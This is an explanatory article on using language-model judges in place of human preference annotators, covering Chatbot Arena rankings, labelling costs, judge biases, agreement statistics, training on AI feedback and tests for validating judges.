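# Language-model judges as a substitute for human preference data

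## How human preferences are collected and how a model judge imitates them

A language-model judge is a large language model that compares or scores other models' answers in place of a person. AI developers use its verdicts to rank models, check whether a new version improves on the last, and supply feedback during training. The verdicts substitute for human preference data, which are records of the answers that people, called annotators, chose from two or more options, or of the scores they gave. Asking annotators is slow and expensive, and since 2023 many developers have asked a model the same questions instead.

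Many tests need neither a human annotator nor a model judge. In a multiple-choice exam, a program compares the model's letter with the answer key. Open-ended requests have no such key. For example, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, asked chatbots to write an engaging travel blog post about a recent trip to Hawaii. Researchers used to score such texts with BLEU (built for translation) or ROUGE (for summaries), which count the words and phrases an answer shares with a reference text. But this overlap can be a poor measure of quality, since a good post about Maui can share almost nothing with a reference post about Honolulu, while a dull one can share a lot. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) points out that such metrics require a target that someone can formalise.

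Tests scored against an answer key can also fail to measure differences that users notice. Zheng and colleagues observed that MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, could not effectively distinguish chat-trained models from their base models, although users strongly preferred the chat-trained ones.

### Asking people

Researchers usually collect human preferences through pairwise comparison, in which a person chooses between two answers to the same prompt. For *AlpacaFarm* (2023), a project that simulated human feedback, researchers asked crowd workers (people paid to do small online tasks) which of two outputs they preferred for a given instruction. Three people labelled each item, and the researchers evaluated the simulated annotators against the majority vote.

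Collecting preferences on specialist material requires specialists. For *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) recruited 51 practising lawyers to assess documents for 30 legal tasks. The lawyers made pairwise choices on some tasks and scored each document against a rubric, a written list of criteria, on others. The researchers had instructed a model to write at three levels of quality, so they knew which document was meant to be better. Pairwise choices matched the intended order 66.9% of the time, and rubric scores 54.2%. Pairwise choices took a median of 1.92 minutes, against 4.73 for rubric scoring. Some of the advantage in accuracy may be an artefact of length, since the better documents were usually longer. When the researchers reversed which document was longer, they estimated that about two thirds of the lawyers' advantage over chance was associated with length.

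Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is a free public website that academic researchers opened in 2023, and it collects preferences from unpaid visitors. A visitor types any prompt, and two unnamed models answer side by side. The visitor can keep chatting before voting for one side, a tie, or "both are bad", and sees the models' names only after voting. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, chose comparisons over scores because they saw no way to get so many strangers to grade by the same standard. They had about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users by January 2024, and *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) put the total at over 3 million. Visitors can also compare models whose names they know, but those votes do not count toward the ranking, according to Arena's *FAQ*.

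There is now decent evidence that collecting comparisons was a good choice. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analyzes 1.26 million Arena votes on pairs of models that did not change between May 2023 and August 2024. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, apparently because people's standards rose as better models came out. The stronger model's share of the decisive votes showed no trend in 2024. Comparisons therefore seem to keep their meaning over time, but an absolute verdict from 2023 means something different from the same verdict a year later.

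### From votes to a ranking

The simplest summary of such votes is the win rate, the share of comparisons in which annotators prefer a given model's answer. But the win rate depends on which other models a model is compared with. A model compared only with weak ones will have a misleadingly high win rate, and on a site with hundreds of models, most pairs are rarely compared.

Arena's answer is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model from 1952 that gives every competitor a single score. The difference between two scores fixes the odds between them. If A has score a and B has score b, then, on the scale that the leaderboard uses,

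P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((b − a)/400))

Suppose A beats B in 75 votes out of 100, and B beats C by the same margin. Each win rate gives odds of 3 to 1, which correspond to a gap of about 191 points. A is then about 382 points above C, and the model predicts that A would beat C with odds of 9 to 1, or 90% of the time, even if nobody has compared them. Real votes are never this consistent, so a program searches for the scores that make all the votes together most probable. Chiang and colleagues also weight each vote inversely to how often the site offers that pairing, so that common pairings don't dominate. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026), an analysis of Arena votes, counts a tie as half a win for each side and drops the "both are bad" votes.

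The formula is useful for reading a leaderboard, because gaps in points look bigger than they are. In 2026 Arena listed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 1506 and gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model, at 1317. With that 189-point gap, the formula still gives the small model a predicted win in about one comparison in four. *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly digest of the rankings by the Chinese technology outlet IT之家, listed first place at 1507 (±5) and second at 1505 (±4) in September 2026. That two-point gap gives the leader a predicted win rate of 50.3%, and the outlet treats gaps inside the margin of error as ties.

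A single score per model also doesn't show how voters disagree with each other. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (2026) gives an example with six models, a to f. In one hypothetical population, 60% of voters rank the models from a down to f and 40% rank them in reverse. In another, the rankings are far more mixed, and every voter's favourite is a, b or c. Both populations produce the same pairwise results and therefore the same Bradley-Terry ranking, with f last, even though f is the favourite of 40% of voters in the first population.

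### What a label costs

The price of a label depends heavily on who gives it and what question they answer. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), which compared training on human labels with training on model labels, estimated the price of each kind of label for preferences between two summaries. Yang and colleagues valued their lawyers' time at $125 to $1,000 an hour, or $4 to $32 a comparison at the median speed, though many of the lawyers worked unpaid. The other recent figures come from simpler labelling jobs than choosing the better answer. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) priced hate-speech labels on TikTok comments, *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) priced sentiment labels, and *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) priced decisions on whether "they" meant one person or several.

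| Task | Price from people | Price from a model |
|---|---|---|
| Better of two summaries (2023) | $0.67 | $0.06 (GPT-4) |
| Better of two legal documents (2026) | $4 to $32 | no figure |
| Hate speech (2026) | $0.083 | $0.001 (GPT-5.2) |
| Sentiment (2026) | £0.41 for three people's labels | $0.36 (GPT-5.2 Pro); $0.0025 (self-hosted model) |
| Singular or plural "they" (2026) | $0.41, or $0.93 per usable label | no figure |

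The two prices in the last row differ because the researchers had to pay every crowd worker but kept only some workers' answers. Checking the answers also takes effort. *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024) collected 1,200 crowd labels within hours for $572, but reviewers then sent rejected items back to the pool of workers about five times.

The price of a comparison by a model judge depends heavily on the model. Providers charge by the token, a fragment of a word, and charge more for tokens the model writes than for those it reads. IT之家 lists Claude Fable 5 at $10 per million tokens read and $50 per million written. At those rates, a comparison that takes 3,000 tokens of reading and 1,000 of writing costs about 8 cents, and a model that reasons at length first could easily cost several times that. The same 4,000 tokens would cost less than a tenth of a cent on glm-5.3-flash, for which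 Arena gives a price of $0.21 per million. A cheap judge therefore costs hundreds of times less than human raters, while the most expensive judges are getting close to the price of crowd workers.

The gap in speed is wider. The pronoun annotators needed one to two hours per 100 examples. Zheng and colleagues paid their annotators, mostly graduate students, $20 for 20 questions, or about $35 an hour, which works out to a little under two minutes per question. A model takes seconds to minutes per item and can process many items at once, at any hour.

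### Inside a judge call

In a judge call, a program fills in a template and sends the result to a language model as an ordinary request. The 2023 template by Zheng and colleagues is a good example.

1. The program pastes in the user's question and the two answers, under the labels "Assistant A" and "Assistant B", with markers to show where each begins and ends.
2. Above them stand the instructions. They ask for an impartial judgment of which assistant followed the user's instructions and answered the question better, and they name the qualities to weigh, among them helpfulness, accuracy, depth and level of detail. They also warn against favouring an answer for its position, its length or the assistant's name.
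3. The model writes a short comparison of the two answers.
4. It ends with a verdict in a fixed form, a single letter in double square brackets: A, B, or C for a tie.
5. The program finds the letter and records it as a vote. From there the arithmetic is the same as for people, and a judge's votes yield a win rate or a Bradley-Terry score in the same way.

In one example, two chatbots were asked to explain, with three examples, how a central bank's bond purchases affect daily life. One repeated several times that the money supply would increase. The other explained the effects on interest rates, inflation and employment. GPT-4, as the judge, preferred the second answer and wrote that the first was repetitive and lacked clear examples.

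The program can read the verdict only if it is in the fixed form from step 4. Vicuna-13B, a small open model of the time, often wrote its verdict as a plain sentence instead, and between 22.5% and 78.8% of its outputs were unusable, depending on the template.

Developers vary what they put in a judge's prompt. For *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a preference dataset that people and models labelled together, the judges received nearly the same written guideline as the human annotators, plus up to eight labelled pairs. Some of those judges could also search the web. A judge without such tools can use only its prompt and what it learned in training. You et al. contrast this fixed-context judging with newer systems that gather evidence before they decide, for instance by running code or looking up a source.

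### Three formats, and asking twice

The call described above is a pairwise comparison. It works well when differences are small, but the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of models. Comparing 10 models takes 45 pairs, while comparing 100 takes 4,950, and each pair needs a verdict on every question.

Single-answer grading avoids this. The judge sees one answer and scores it, from 1 to 10 in the template of Zheng and colleagues, so 100 models need only 100 scores per question. They warn that this format may miss subtle differences between answers, and that scores are likely to shift more than pairwise verdicts if the judge model changes. The two formats can also disagree. Li, Dong and colleagues (2024) note in their survey *LLMs-as-Judges* that a judge may give one answer a 5 and another a 4, then fail to prefer the first when comparing the two directly. A judge can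 also prefer x to y and y to z without preferring x to z.

For questions with a right answer, the prompt can include a reference answer, which is a trusted solution to grade against. Zheng and colleagues give an example of why a judge may need one. Asked for the total price of five books at $20, three at $30 and two at $45, GPT-4 correctly answered $280. But when it judged two wrong answers to the same question, $115 and $295, it produced a calculation that ended in $295. The researchers then had GPT-4 solve each problem without seeing the answers, and put its solution in the judging prompt. In a small test on maths questions, this cut wrong verdicts from 14 in 20 to 3 in 20.

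The order of the answers can also decide a pairwise judge's verdict. When GPT-4 compared two lists of tips on Japanese business etiquette, it rated whichever list came first as more detailed. The standard precaution is to ask twice, with the order swapped, and record a win only if the same answer wins both times. Conflicting verdicts count as a tie. This doubles the cost. A cheaper alternative is to ask once, in random order, so that the effect averages out over many comparisons, though position may still affect any single verdict.

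### Measuring agreement

To test whether a judge can stand in for people, researchers give both the same items and measure the agreement rate, which is the share of items on which two raters give the same verdict. The rate depends on which verdicts are allowed. Two raters who guess at random agree a third of the time if they choose evenly among A, B and a tie, and half the time if ties are left out. The rate also depends on how the human votes are counted. If three annotators vote A, A and B, only one of the three pairs of annotators agrees, a rate of 33%, but a judge that votes A agrees with two of the three annotators, a rate of 67%. Zheng and colleagues, who use this example, therefore also compare the judge with the majority vote.

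Two raters can agree at a high rate by chance. If each picks answer A 90% of the time, independently and without reading the answers, they both pick A on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of items and both pick B on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, so they agree on 82%. Something similar can happen in practice if answer A always comes from a much stronger model.

Chance-corrected agreement takes the luck out. Cohen's kappa, the usual measure for two raters, is

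kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

where the expected agreement is what the raters' overall habits would produce by chance. The two raters above get (0.82 − 0.82) / 0.18 = 0. Had they agreed on 90% of items with the same habits, kappa would be 0.44. Two raters who each pick A half the time and agree on 82% of items get 0.64, so the pair with the lower agreement rate has the higher kappa.

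Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement, where expected disagreement is calculated from all raters' labels pooled together. It works with any number of raters and allows for items that some of them skipped, which makes it convenient for crowdsourced labels. On a rating scale, it can also count 7 versus 8 as a smaller disagreement than 2 versus 9.

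## The case for substitution

Developers who replace annotators with a model mostly accept human judgment as the standard. Zheng and colleagues call human evaluation the gold standard but say it is too slow and costly to repeat for every new version of a model. They found that a strong judge agrees with people about as often as people agree with each other. If that is right, asking the judge is about as good as asking one more person, and far cheaper. They had some reason to expect this agreement, because companies had already trained models like GPT-4 on human feedback, and the models had presumably learned some of what people prefer.

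Supporters also argue that a judge's mistakes on single answers should largely cancel out over hundreds of prompts, so a ranking can be right even when many of the verdicts behind it are wrong. They add that human evaluators like models trained on a judge's preferences about as much as those trained on human preferences.

### GPT-4 and 58 annotators

For the agreement study, Zheng and colleagues wrote MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions, each with a follow-up, in eight categories including writing, roleplay, maths and coding. For example, the chatbot had to write a blog post about Hawaii, then rewrite it so that every sentence began with the letter A. Six models answered, from GPT-4 down to LLaMA-13B, a base model without chat training. The 58 annotators, mostly graduate students, each judged at least 20 questions, and together they cast about 3,000 votes. GPT-4 judged every pair of answers in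 both orders. For a larger and less controlled test, the researchers also drew 3,000 votes at random from the first 30,000 on Chatbot Arena.

| Votes | GPT-4 and a person | Two people |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench first answers, ties left out | 85% | 81% |
| MT-Bench follow-ups, ties left out | 85% | 82% |
| MT-Bench first answers, ties counted | 66% | 63% |
| MT-Bench follow-ups, ties counted | 66% | 67% |
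| Chatbot Arena, ties left out | 87% | no figure |
| Chatbot Arena, ties counted | 64% | no figure |

Chatbot Arena gives no figure for two people because only the visitor who typed the prompt votes on the answers.

The higher figures exclude every comparison that either side called a tie and every one in which GPT-4 changed its verdict when the order changed. On the first MT-Bench answers, the researchers could match 1,343 pairs of verdicts from GPT-4 and a person, but only 859 were decisive on both sides. GPT-4 agrees with people about as often as they agree with each other under either way of counting, but the agreement rate is over 80% only when ties and inconsistent verdicts are excluded.

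The researchers also calculated the highest agreement with annotators that any judge could have reached. A judge that always voted with the majority of the annotators would have matched an individual annotator on 90% of the decisive first-answer votes, and on 81% with ties counted. GPT-4's 66% is well below the 81% limit. The limit is generous, though, because each annotator's own vote counts toward the majority.

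The study also tested GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1, an early Anthropic model, as judges. On the decisive Chatbot Arena votes, they agreed with people 83% and 84% of the time, nearly as often as GPT-4. But their verdicts changed more often when the order of the answers changed, so they gave fewer decisive verdicts, and their agreement fell to 54% and 53% when ties were counted. When GPT-4 scored the answers one at a time, it did about as well on decisive votes, at 85%, but gave more ties. Annotators who saw GPT-4's explanation for a verdict they disagreed with usually called it reasonable.

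Agreement also depended on how similar the two models' win rates were. GPT-4 and people agreed on about 70% of decisive votes when the win rates were similar, and on nearly 100% for the most unequal pairs. Some pairs were very unequal, such as GPT-4, which averaged 8.99 out of 10 on MT-Bench, and LLaMA-13B, which averaged 2.61. A developer comparing this month's version of a model with last month's should probably expect agreement closer to 70%.

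### Order, padding and arithmetic

The same study tested whether the order of the answers affected the judges' verdicts. The researchers had GPT-3.5 answer each first question twice, then showed each pair of answers to the judges in both orders. This was a hard test because the answers were very similar, and even people could not always tell them apart. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders 65% of the time, GPT-3.5 46% and Claude-v1 only 24%. Claude-v1 chose whichever answer came first in three quarters of cases. GPT-4 was consistent on 86% of the maths and coding questions but only 36% of the humanities ones. When the answers came from GPT-3.5 and LLaMA-13B, which differ a lot in quality, its consistency rose to 98.8%.

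For the padding test, the researchers took 23 answers that contained a numbered list. They had GPT-4 rephrase the items without adding information, then put the rephrased items before the originals, so that a list of five became a list of ten. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 each preferred the padded answer in 21 of the 23 cases, while GPT-4 preferred it in 2.

Even GPT-4 was weak at judging maths answers. Showing it a reference answer helped more than asking it to solve the problem itself before grading. When asked to solve the problem first, it still gave 6 wrong verdicts in 20, because it sometimes copied an error from the answers it was grading. One chatbot claimed that 20 whole numbers satisfy |x + 5| < 10. GPT-4 reached the same wrong total while judging, although it found the correct 19 when given the question alone.

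The researchers also suspected that judges favour their own answers. GPT-4 gave itself a 10% higher win rate than people did, and Claude-v1 gave itself a 25% higher one, but GPT-3.5 showed no such preference. They had too little data to determine whether the bias was real.

The agreement figures above already reflect asking the judge twice. The researchers also tried two other remedies. Putting three worked examples in the prompt raised GPT-4's consistency from 65% to 77.5%, but it made each call four times as expensive and did not improve agreement with people, so they left the examples out. They then trained Vicuna-13B, the small model that gave so many unusable verdicts, on 20,000 Chatbot Arena votes. After training, it agreed with people on 85.5% of decisive votes, and on 56.8% with ties counted. A cheap judge can evidently learn a good deal from human votes, although this still requires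 collecting those votes.

Zheng and colleagues admit that their study "largely neglects safety". They measured helpfulness and combined accuracy, relevance and creativity in one verdict. They expected that a judge with a different prompt could also assess honesty and harmlessness, but they did not test this. They recommended using judges to supplement tests with an answer key.

### Averaging over many prompts

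A developer usually wants to know which model is better overall, and can live with errors on individual prompts. Suppose people would prefer a model's answer on a share w of prompts, and the judge gets a share e of its verdicts wrong, at random. The judge's win rate for the model is then

w(1 − e) + (1 − w)e = e + (1 − 2e)w

If the judge is wrong on 20% of prompts, a model with a true win rate of 60% gets 56%, and one with a true win rate of 70% gets 62%. The gap shrinks from 10 points to 6, but the order stays the same. To tell these models apart as reliably as people could, the developer needs roughly 2.8 times as many prompts. If each of the judge's labels costs a tenth as much as a human label, using the judge is still cheaper.

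Averaging only works, however, if the judge's errors are random. If the judge favours particular models, such as those that write long answers, adding prompts only makes the wrong result more precise. Researchers therefore check the averages by comparing a judge's ranking of many models with a ranking from human votes. The usual measure is Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if the two rankings are identical, about 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

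AlpacaEval is a benchmark with 805 instructions. In its 2024 version, GPT-4 Turbo compares each model's answers with answers it wrote itself. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) reports a correlation of 0.94 between AlpacaEval's and Chatbot Arena's rankings of 38 models. But the benchmark was easy to game. GPT-4 Turbo's win rate against its own ordinary answers was 64.3% when it was told to answer in as much detail as possible, and 22.9% when it was told to be concise.

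To correct for this, Dubois and colleagues fitted a logistic regression that predicts the judge's preference from which model wrote the answer, how much longer it is than the baseline's answer, and how hard the instruction is. They then set the length difference to zero to estimate what the win rate would be if both answers were equally long. After the correction, the verbose and concise versions of GPT-4 Turbo scored 51.6% and 41.9%, and the correlation with Chatbot Arena rose to 0.98. With only 38 models, that rise could be due to chance (p = 0.07), but the drop in sensitivity to length is large. The correction also moved several proprietary models up the ranking and some open ones down. Dubois and colleagues think developers of open models may have been exploiting the judge's bias toward longer answers.

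Arena-Hard uses more difficult prompts. In *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024) started with 200,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, had GPT-4 Turbo score them for qualities such as specificity and complexity, and kept 500 demanding ones on 250 topics. The judge writes its own solution to each prompt, then compares the model's answer with one from an early version of GPT-4, once in each order. The 1,000 judgments needed to evaluate a model cost about $20.

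| Benchmark | Human ranking used for comparison | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | Chatbot Arena, 38 models | 0.94 |
| AlpacaEval, corrected for length | Chatbot Arena, 38 models | 0.98 |
| MT-Bench | Chatbot Arena, English prompts, 20 models | 0.90 |
| Arena-Hard | Chatbot Arena, English prompts, 20 models | 0.93 |
| Arena-Hard | Chatbot Arena, hard English prompts | 0.97 |
| Arena-Hard, corrected for style | Chatbot Arena, hard English prompts, corrected for style | 0.99 |

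The last figure, 98.6% before rounding, is the correlation between two rankings, one from the judge's verdicts and one from human votes, after Li and colleagues adjusted both for length and formatting. People often quote it as Arena-Hard's correlation with human preferences, but it only measures agreement on what remains once those effects are removed. Without the adjustments, the correlation is 0.93.

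The correlation with the human ranking also depended heavily on the choice of judge. On the same 500 prompts, it was 0.95 for Gemini 1.5 Pro, 0.77 for Claude 3 Opus and 0.71 for Llama 3 70B. Combining the verdicts of GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro gave 0.97. Since all the judges had the same number of prompts, some must have made errors that did not cancel out.

A benchmark can also have a high correlation and still fail to tell similar models apart. Li and colleagues found that 87.4% of model pairs had non-overlapping confidence intervals on Arena-Hard, but only 22.6% did on MT-Bench, despite MT-Bench's correlation of 0.90. The 20 models ranged from GPT-4 Turbo to Llama 2, and it isn't very hard to put most of such a list in the right order. The correlations are therefore strong evidence that a good judge in 2024 could rank a broad range of chatbots, but weaker evidence that it could pick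 the better of two similar ones.

### Training on a model's preferences

Developers also use preference data to train models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), annotators compare pairs of answers, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict their choices. They then train the chatbot to write answers that the reward model scores highly. Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) works the same way, except that a judge makes the comparisons. In 2022 Anthropic trained a model partly on AI preferences for its Constitutional AI project but, as *RLAIF vs. RLHF* points out, did not measure how those preferences compared with human ones.

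*AlpacaFarm*, an early comparison of this kind, built a cheap simulation for trying out training methods before paying for human labels. The researchers trained LLaMA 7B, a small open model, on 10,000 examples of following instructions. They then paid crowd workers about $3,000 to choose between two of its outputs for each of another 10,000 instructions. The simulation used 13 annotators, each a different combination of model and prompt. These agreed with the majority of three people 65% of the time, and a fourth person agreed with that majority 66% of the time. A thousand labels cost $12 from the simulated annotators and $300 from people. The researchers had selected the crowd workers for agreeing with them, keeping only the 16 of 34 candidates who matched the researchers' own choices more than 70% of the time.

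The simulation predicted well which methods would work. The researchers compared 11 systems, including well-known models and several they had trained themselves in different ways. They ranked the systems once with simulated labels and evaluation, and once with human labels and evaluation. The rank correlation was 0.98, or 0.94 for the systems they had trained themselves. The simulated annotators matched the human majority only 65% of the time, yet they produced a good ranking, which is probably the best illustration of the argument about averages.

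Training a model for actual use on the simulated labels worked less well. Human evaluators compared the models with Davinci003, an OpenAI model of the time:

| Training | Win rate with human evaluators |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 44% |
| Reinforcement learning on human labels | 55% |
| Reinforcement learning on labels from a single GPT-4 prompt | 50% |
| Reinforcement learning on labels from the noisy simulation | 43% |

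GPT-4's labels thus gave roughly half the improvement that human labels did, and the noisy simulation's labels gave none. The researchers had flipped a quarter of the labels in that simulation to imitate how people disagree with each other and with themselves. With human labels, optimising too hard for the reward model's score eventually made the answers worse. The noisy simulation reproduced this but the single GPT-4 prompt did not, so developers relying on that prompt would have been likely to optimise for too long. The noisy labels were therefore better for predicting how a method would do with people, even though GPT-4's labels were better for training.

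*RLAIF vs. RLHF*, by researchers at Google, reports a more favourable result. They trained small models to summarise Reddit posts, converse helpfully and avoid harmful replies. For each task, they trained one reward model on the original human preferences and another on preferences from PaLM 2 Large, a Google model much bigger than the ones being trained. Human evaluators then compared the results, with three people rating each item.

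Evaluators preferred the AI-feedback model's summaries to the starting model's 71% of the time, and the human-feedback model's summaries to the starting model's 73% of the time. For helpful conversation, the figures were 63% and 64%. Neither difference was statistically significant, and in direct comparisons the evaluators liked the two kinds of model equally. They rated 88% of the AI-feedback model's replies harmless, compared with 76% for the human-feedback model and 64% for the starting model.

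Both kinds of training made the summaries longer, which evaluators tend to like. Correcting for length lowered the win rates to 59% with AI feedback and 61% with human feedback. Much of the apparent improvement therefore came from length, but the two methods were still about equal.

It is somewhat puzzling that the AI labels did so well, because the reward models trained on them were worse at predicting human choices on all three tasks. For helpfulness, their accuracy was 67.8%, against 76.0% for the models trained on human labels. The researchers conclude that this accuracy is only a rough guide to how useful a reward model will be. Yet the quality of the labels did seem to matter. The researchers tried two prompts for the judge, one of which matched human choices on 76.1% of summaries and the other on 78.0%. Evaluators preferred the model trained with the second prompt 59% of the time.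 Adding AI labels to the human ones brought no improvement over human labels alone.

The researchers compared the judge's 78.0% with an earlier estimate that people agree with each other on 73% to 77% of these summaries. That comparison probably makes the judge look better than it is, because they tested it only on summaries where the annotator was very confident. Judges also had to be large to agree with people this often. The smallest PaLM 2 model did so only 62.7% of the time.

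Even if AI feedback were slightly worse than human feedback, it is so much cheaper that a developer could afford many more comparisons. But the researchers thought that trained human experts should remain the standard for medicine, law and employment.

The two studies don't quite agree, possibly because their tasks differ. Summarising Reddit posts is a narrower task than following the open-ended instructions in AlpacaFarm. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a review of the statistics behind these methods, says that AI feedback can match human feedback on summaries and dialogue at a much lower cost, but that it inherits many of the same problems.

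### Judges in 2026

Recent judges are far more capable than GPT-4 was in 2023, but they mostly agree with human preferences no more often than it did. *DSArena* (Sun, Huang et al., 2026) collected votes from people who had uploaded their own data and asked for an analysis. Two AI agents each wrote a full report, and the user picked the better one. On 500 of these votes, with no ties allowed, GPT-5.6 Luna agreed with the users 66.2% of the time, MiMo V2.6 Pro 66.6% and Claude Sonnet 5.5 67.2%.

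Comparing two long statistical reports is harder than comparing two chatbot answers from 2023, so judges have not necessarily got worse. Each pair of reports also had only one voter, so there is no measure of how often humans agree with each other to compare the judges against.

However, the judges' rankings of the 12 models correlated only 0.46 to 0.64 with the users' ranking. Some of this disagreement is noise, because each model appeared in only about 83 of the 500 comparisons, but some comes from a consistent difference in preferences. Users chose the report with more figures 69.7% of the time, compared with an average of 56.7% for the judges. The judges were more likely than users to choose the analysis that had made more use of software tools. Averaging over more prompts would reduce the noise but would not remove this difference.

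Two other studies did measure how well people agree with each other, and the judge compared favorably in both. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), 288 people chose between pairs of written arguments. Two people agreed only 56% of the time, while the judge matched the majority 72% of the time. Because a majority is easier to match than an individual, the researchers also removed one person at a time and checked whether the judge or that person was closer to everyone else. The judge was at least as close 84% of the time. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), a GPT-5.5 judge compared research reports and agreed with individual experts on 68% of judgments, more often than two experts agreed with each other. That test had only 10 pairs of reports, and the confidence interval runs from 54% to 80%.

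Judges did poorly on *LLMAdBench* (2026), which covers advertising inside chatbot answers. People could choose either answer or a tie, and the majority vote of eight judges matched their choices only about half the time. A small model trained on human preferences did better than the eight-judge vote.

Judges have spread well beyond chatbots. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, describes how developers first used AI feedback to replace preference labels, then to evaluate models, and more recently to score answers against rubrics during training, in subjects where no program can check the answer. Judges are now common enough in research on text generation that *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (2026), a review of evaluation methods from 2020 to 2025, checked whether researchers who used both a judge and people had compared the two. The review used a language model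 to do this check.

Health researchers also use judges to grade answers against expert-written criteria. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), a study of an AI coach for dental hygiene, still cites the 2023 finding of over 80% agreement when it introduces the method. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) is more cautious, accepting substitution for low-stakes tasks with a well-defined quality to measure but keeping expert ratings as the standard for safety and mental health.

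## The case for testing each task before replacing people

Other researchers think results like these cannot justify replacing people on every task. A judge that agrees with people about chatbot answers may disagree with them about safety or medical advice. So these researchers think anyone who wants to replace annotators should first show, with human labels from the same task, that the judge does the job about as well. They don't oppose judges as such, and some have designed statistical tests that a judge can pass.

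### Twenty tasks, very uneven agreement

*LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues, 2024) introduces JUDGE-BENCH, a collection of 20 existing datasets with over 70,000 items that people had already labelled. The tasks range from rating translations to spotting toxic messages and checking the steps of a maths solution. The researchers gave eleven models the original annotators' instructions where these were available. They measured the models' agreement with the human labels using Cohen's kappa for categories and Spearman's correlation for scores. Where several people had labelled each item, the researchers also estimated a human ceiling, which is how well a single annotator agrees with the annotators' combined label.

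The results for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, show how much the task matters:

| Task | Measure | GPT-4o | Human ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | kappa | 0.84 | no figure |
| Factual consistency of summaries | kappa | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Quality of recipes | correlation | 0.78 | 0.65 |
| English to German translation (2020) | correlation | 0.63 | 0.81 |
| Replies in conversations about a topic | kappa | 0.05 | 0.58 |
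| Medical safety | kappa | 0.01 | no figure |
| Safety of chatbot conversations | kappa | −0.24 | 0.27 |

GPT-4o did better than a typical annotator on recipes, but it agreed with people about the safety of conversations less often than expected by chance. This was partly because models often refused to answer or gave an explanation instead of a label, and the researchers replaced those responses with random labels. But random labels only pull kappa toward zero, the level expected by chance, so the models' real verdicts must also have differed from people's.

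No model was best at every task. Mixtral-8x22B, an open model, beat GPT-4o at judging whether sentences were grammatical (0.54 against 0.34) and at rating summaries (0.54 against 0.35). Asking the models to reason before answering did not reliably help. All of them agreed better with people on text written by humans than on text from other models, which is a problem because developers mostly use judges on text from models. Bavaresco and colleagues did not set out to study preferences between two answers, so their results are only indirect evidence about that use. They recommend checking a judge against people on each task before using it.

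Agreement also depends on which people the model is compared with. On the scored tasks in JUDGE-BENCH, models agreed more with non-experts than with experts, but the two kinds of annotator had mostly worked on different datasets. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, used two panels that had rated the same 1,600 summaries, and found the opposite. The scores of Qwen2.5-32B, an open model, had an average correlation of 0.55 with the ratings of three experts and 0.04 with those of five crowd workers. Each crowd worker's ratings had a correlation of about 0.62 with the average of the other four, so the crowd workers were not answering at random. The experts' ratings predicted the crowd workers' ratings no better than Qwen's scores did.

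Narayanan could not determine why the panels differed. The experts rated everything twice and could see each other's scores the second time, while the crowd workers rated once and alone. A developer who tested this judge would have found it either decent or useless, depending on which panel they had hired.

### Comparing the judge with each annotator

Advice to validate a judge is hard to follow without a pass mark. A kappa of 0.5 may be excellent where people barely agree and poor where they nearly always do. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a rule based on whether the judge is about as good as one more annotator. At least three people label the same sample, usually 50 to 100 items, and so does the judge. The researcher then does the following:

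1. Set one annotator aside. For each item, work out what share of the other annotators gave the same label as the judge, and what share gave the same label as the annotator set aside. (With numerical scores, use the distance from the others' scores instead.)
2. Count the items on which the judge matched the others at least as well as the annotator did, and the items on which the annotator matched them at least as well as the judge did. Ties count for both.
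3. Compare the two counts, as shares of all items, and allow the judge to be behind by a certain margin because it is so much cheaper. The judge wins if the data show that it is behind by less than this margin.
4. Do the same for every other annotator, and correct for having run several significance tests.
5. Accept the judge if it wins against at least half of the annotators.

Suppose three experts label 100 items, and we compare the judge with one of them by how closely each matches the other two. The judge is closer on 18 items, the expert is closer on 22, and they tie on 60. Counting ties for both, the judge does at least as well on 78% of items and the expert on 82%, so the judge is 4 points behind. Calderon and colleagues suggest a margin of 20 points for experts, and these data are enough to rule out a gap that large (p = 0.007), so the judge would win. If the same labels had come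 from crowd workers, the suggested margin would be 10 points, which the data cannot rule out (p = 0.17), and the judge would lose.

This is an example of non-inferiority testing, which medical researchers use to show that a cheaper or safer drug is not much worse than the existing one. An ordinary significance test assumes there is no difference. A researcher with only 20 items will usually fail to find one, and may mistake this for evidence that the judge is as good as people. A non-inferiority test instead assumes that the judge is worse by more than the margin. The judge passes only if there is enough evidence to reject that assumption, so it fails when there are too few items.

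Whether a judge passes depends heavily on the margin. When Calderon and colleagues varied it, nearly all the judges they examined passed with a margin above 30 points, and nearly all failed with one below 5. Their suggested margins give a judge the most leeway when it replaces the most expert people, because experts cost the most and are the hardest to match. Researchers can choose another margin if they can justify it, and can require more than half of the wins where mistakes are serious.

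### What passed in 2025

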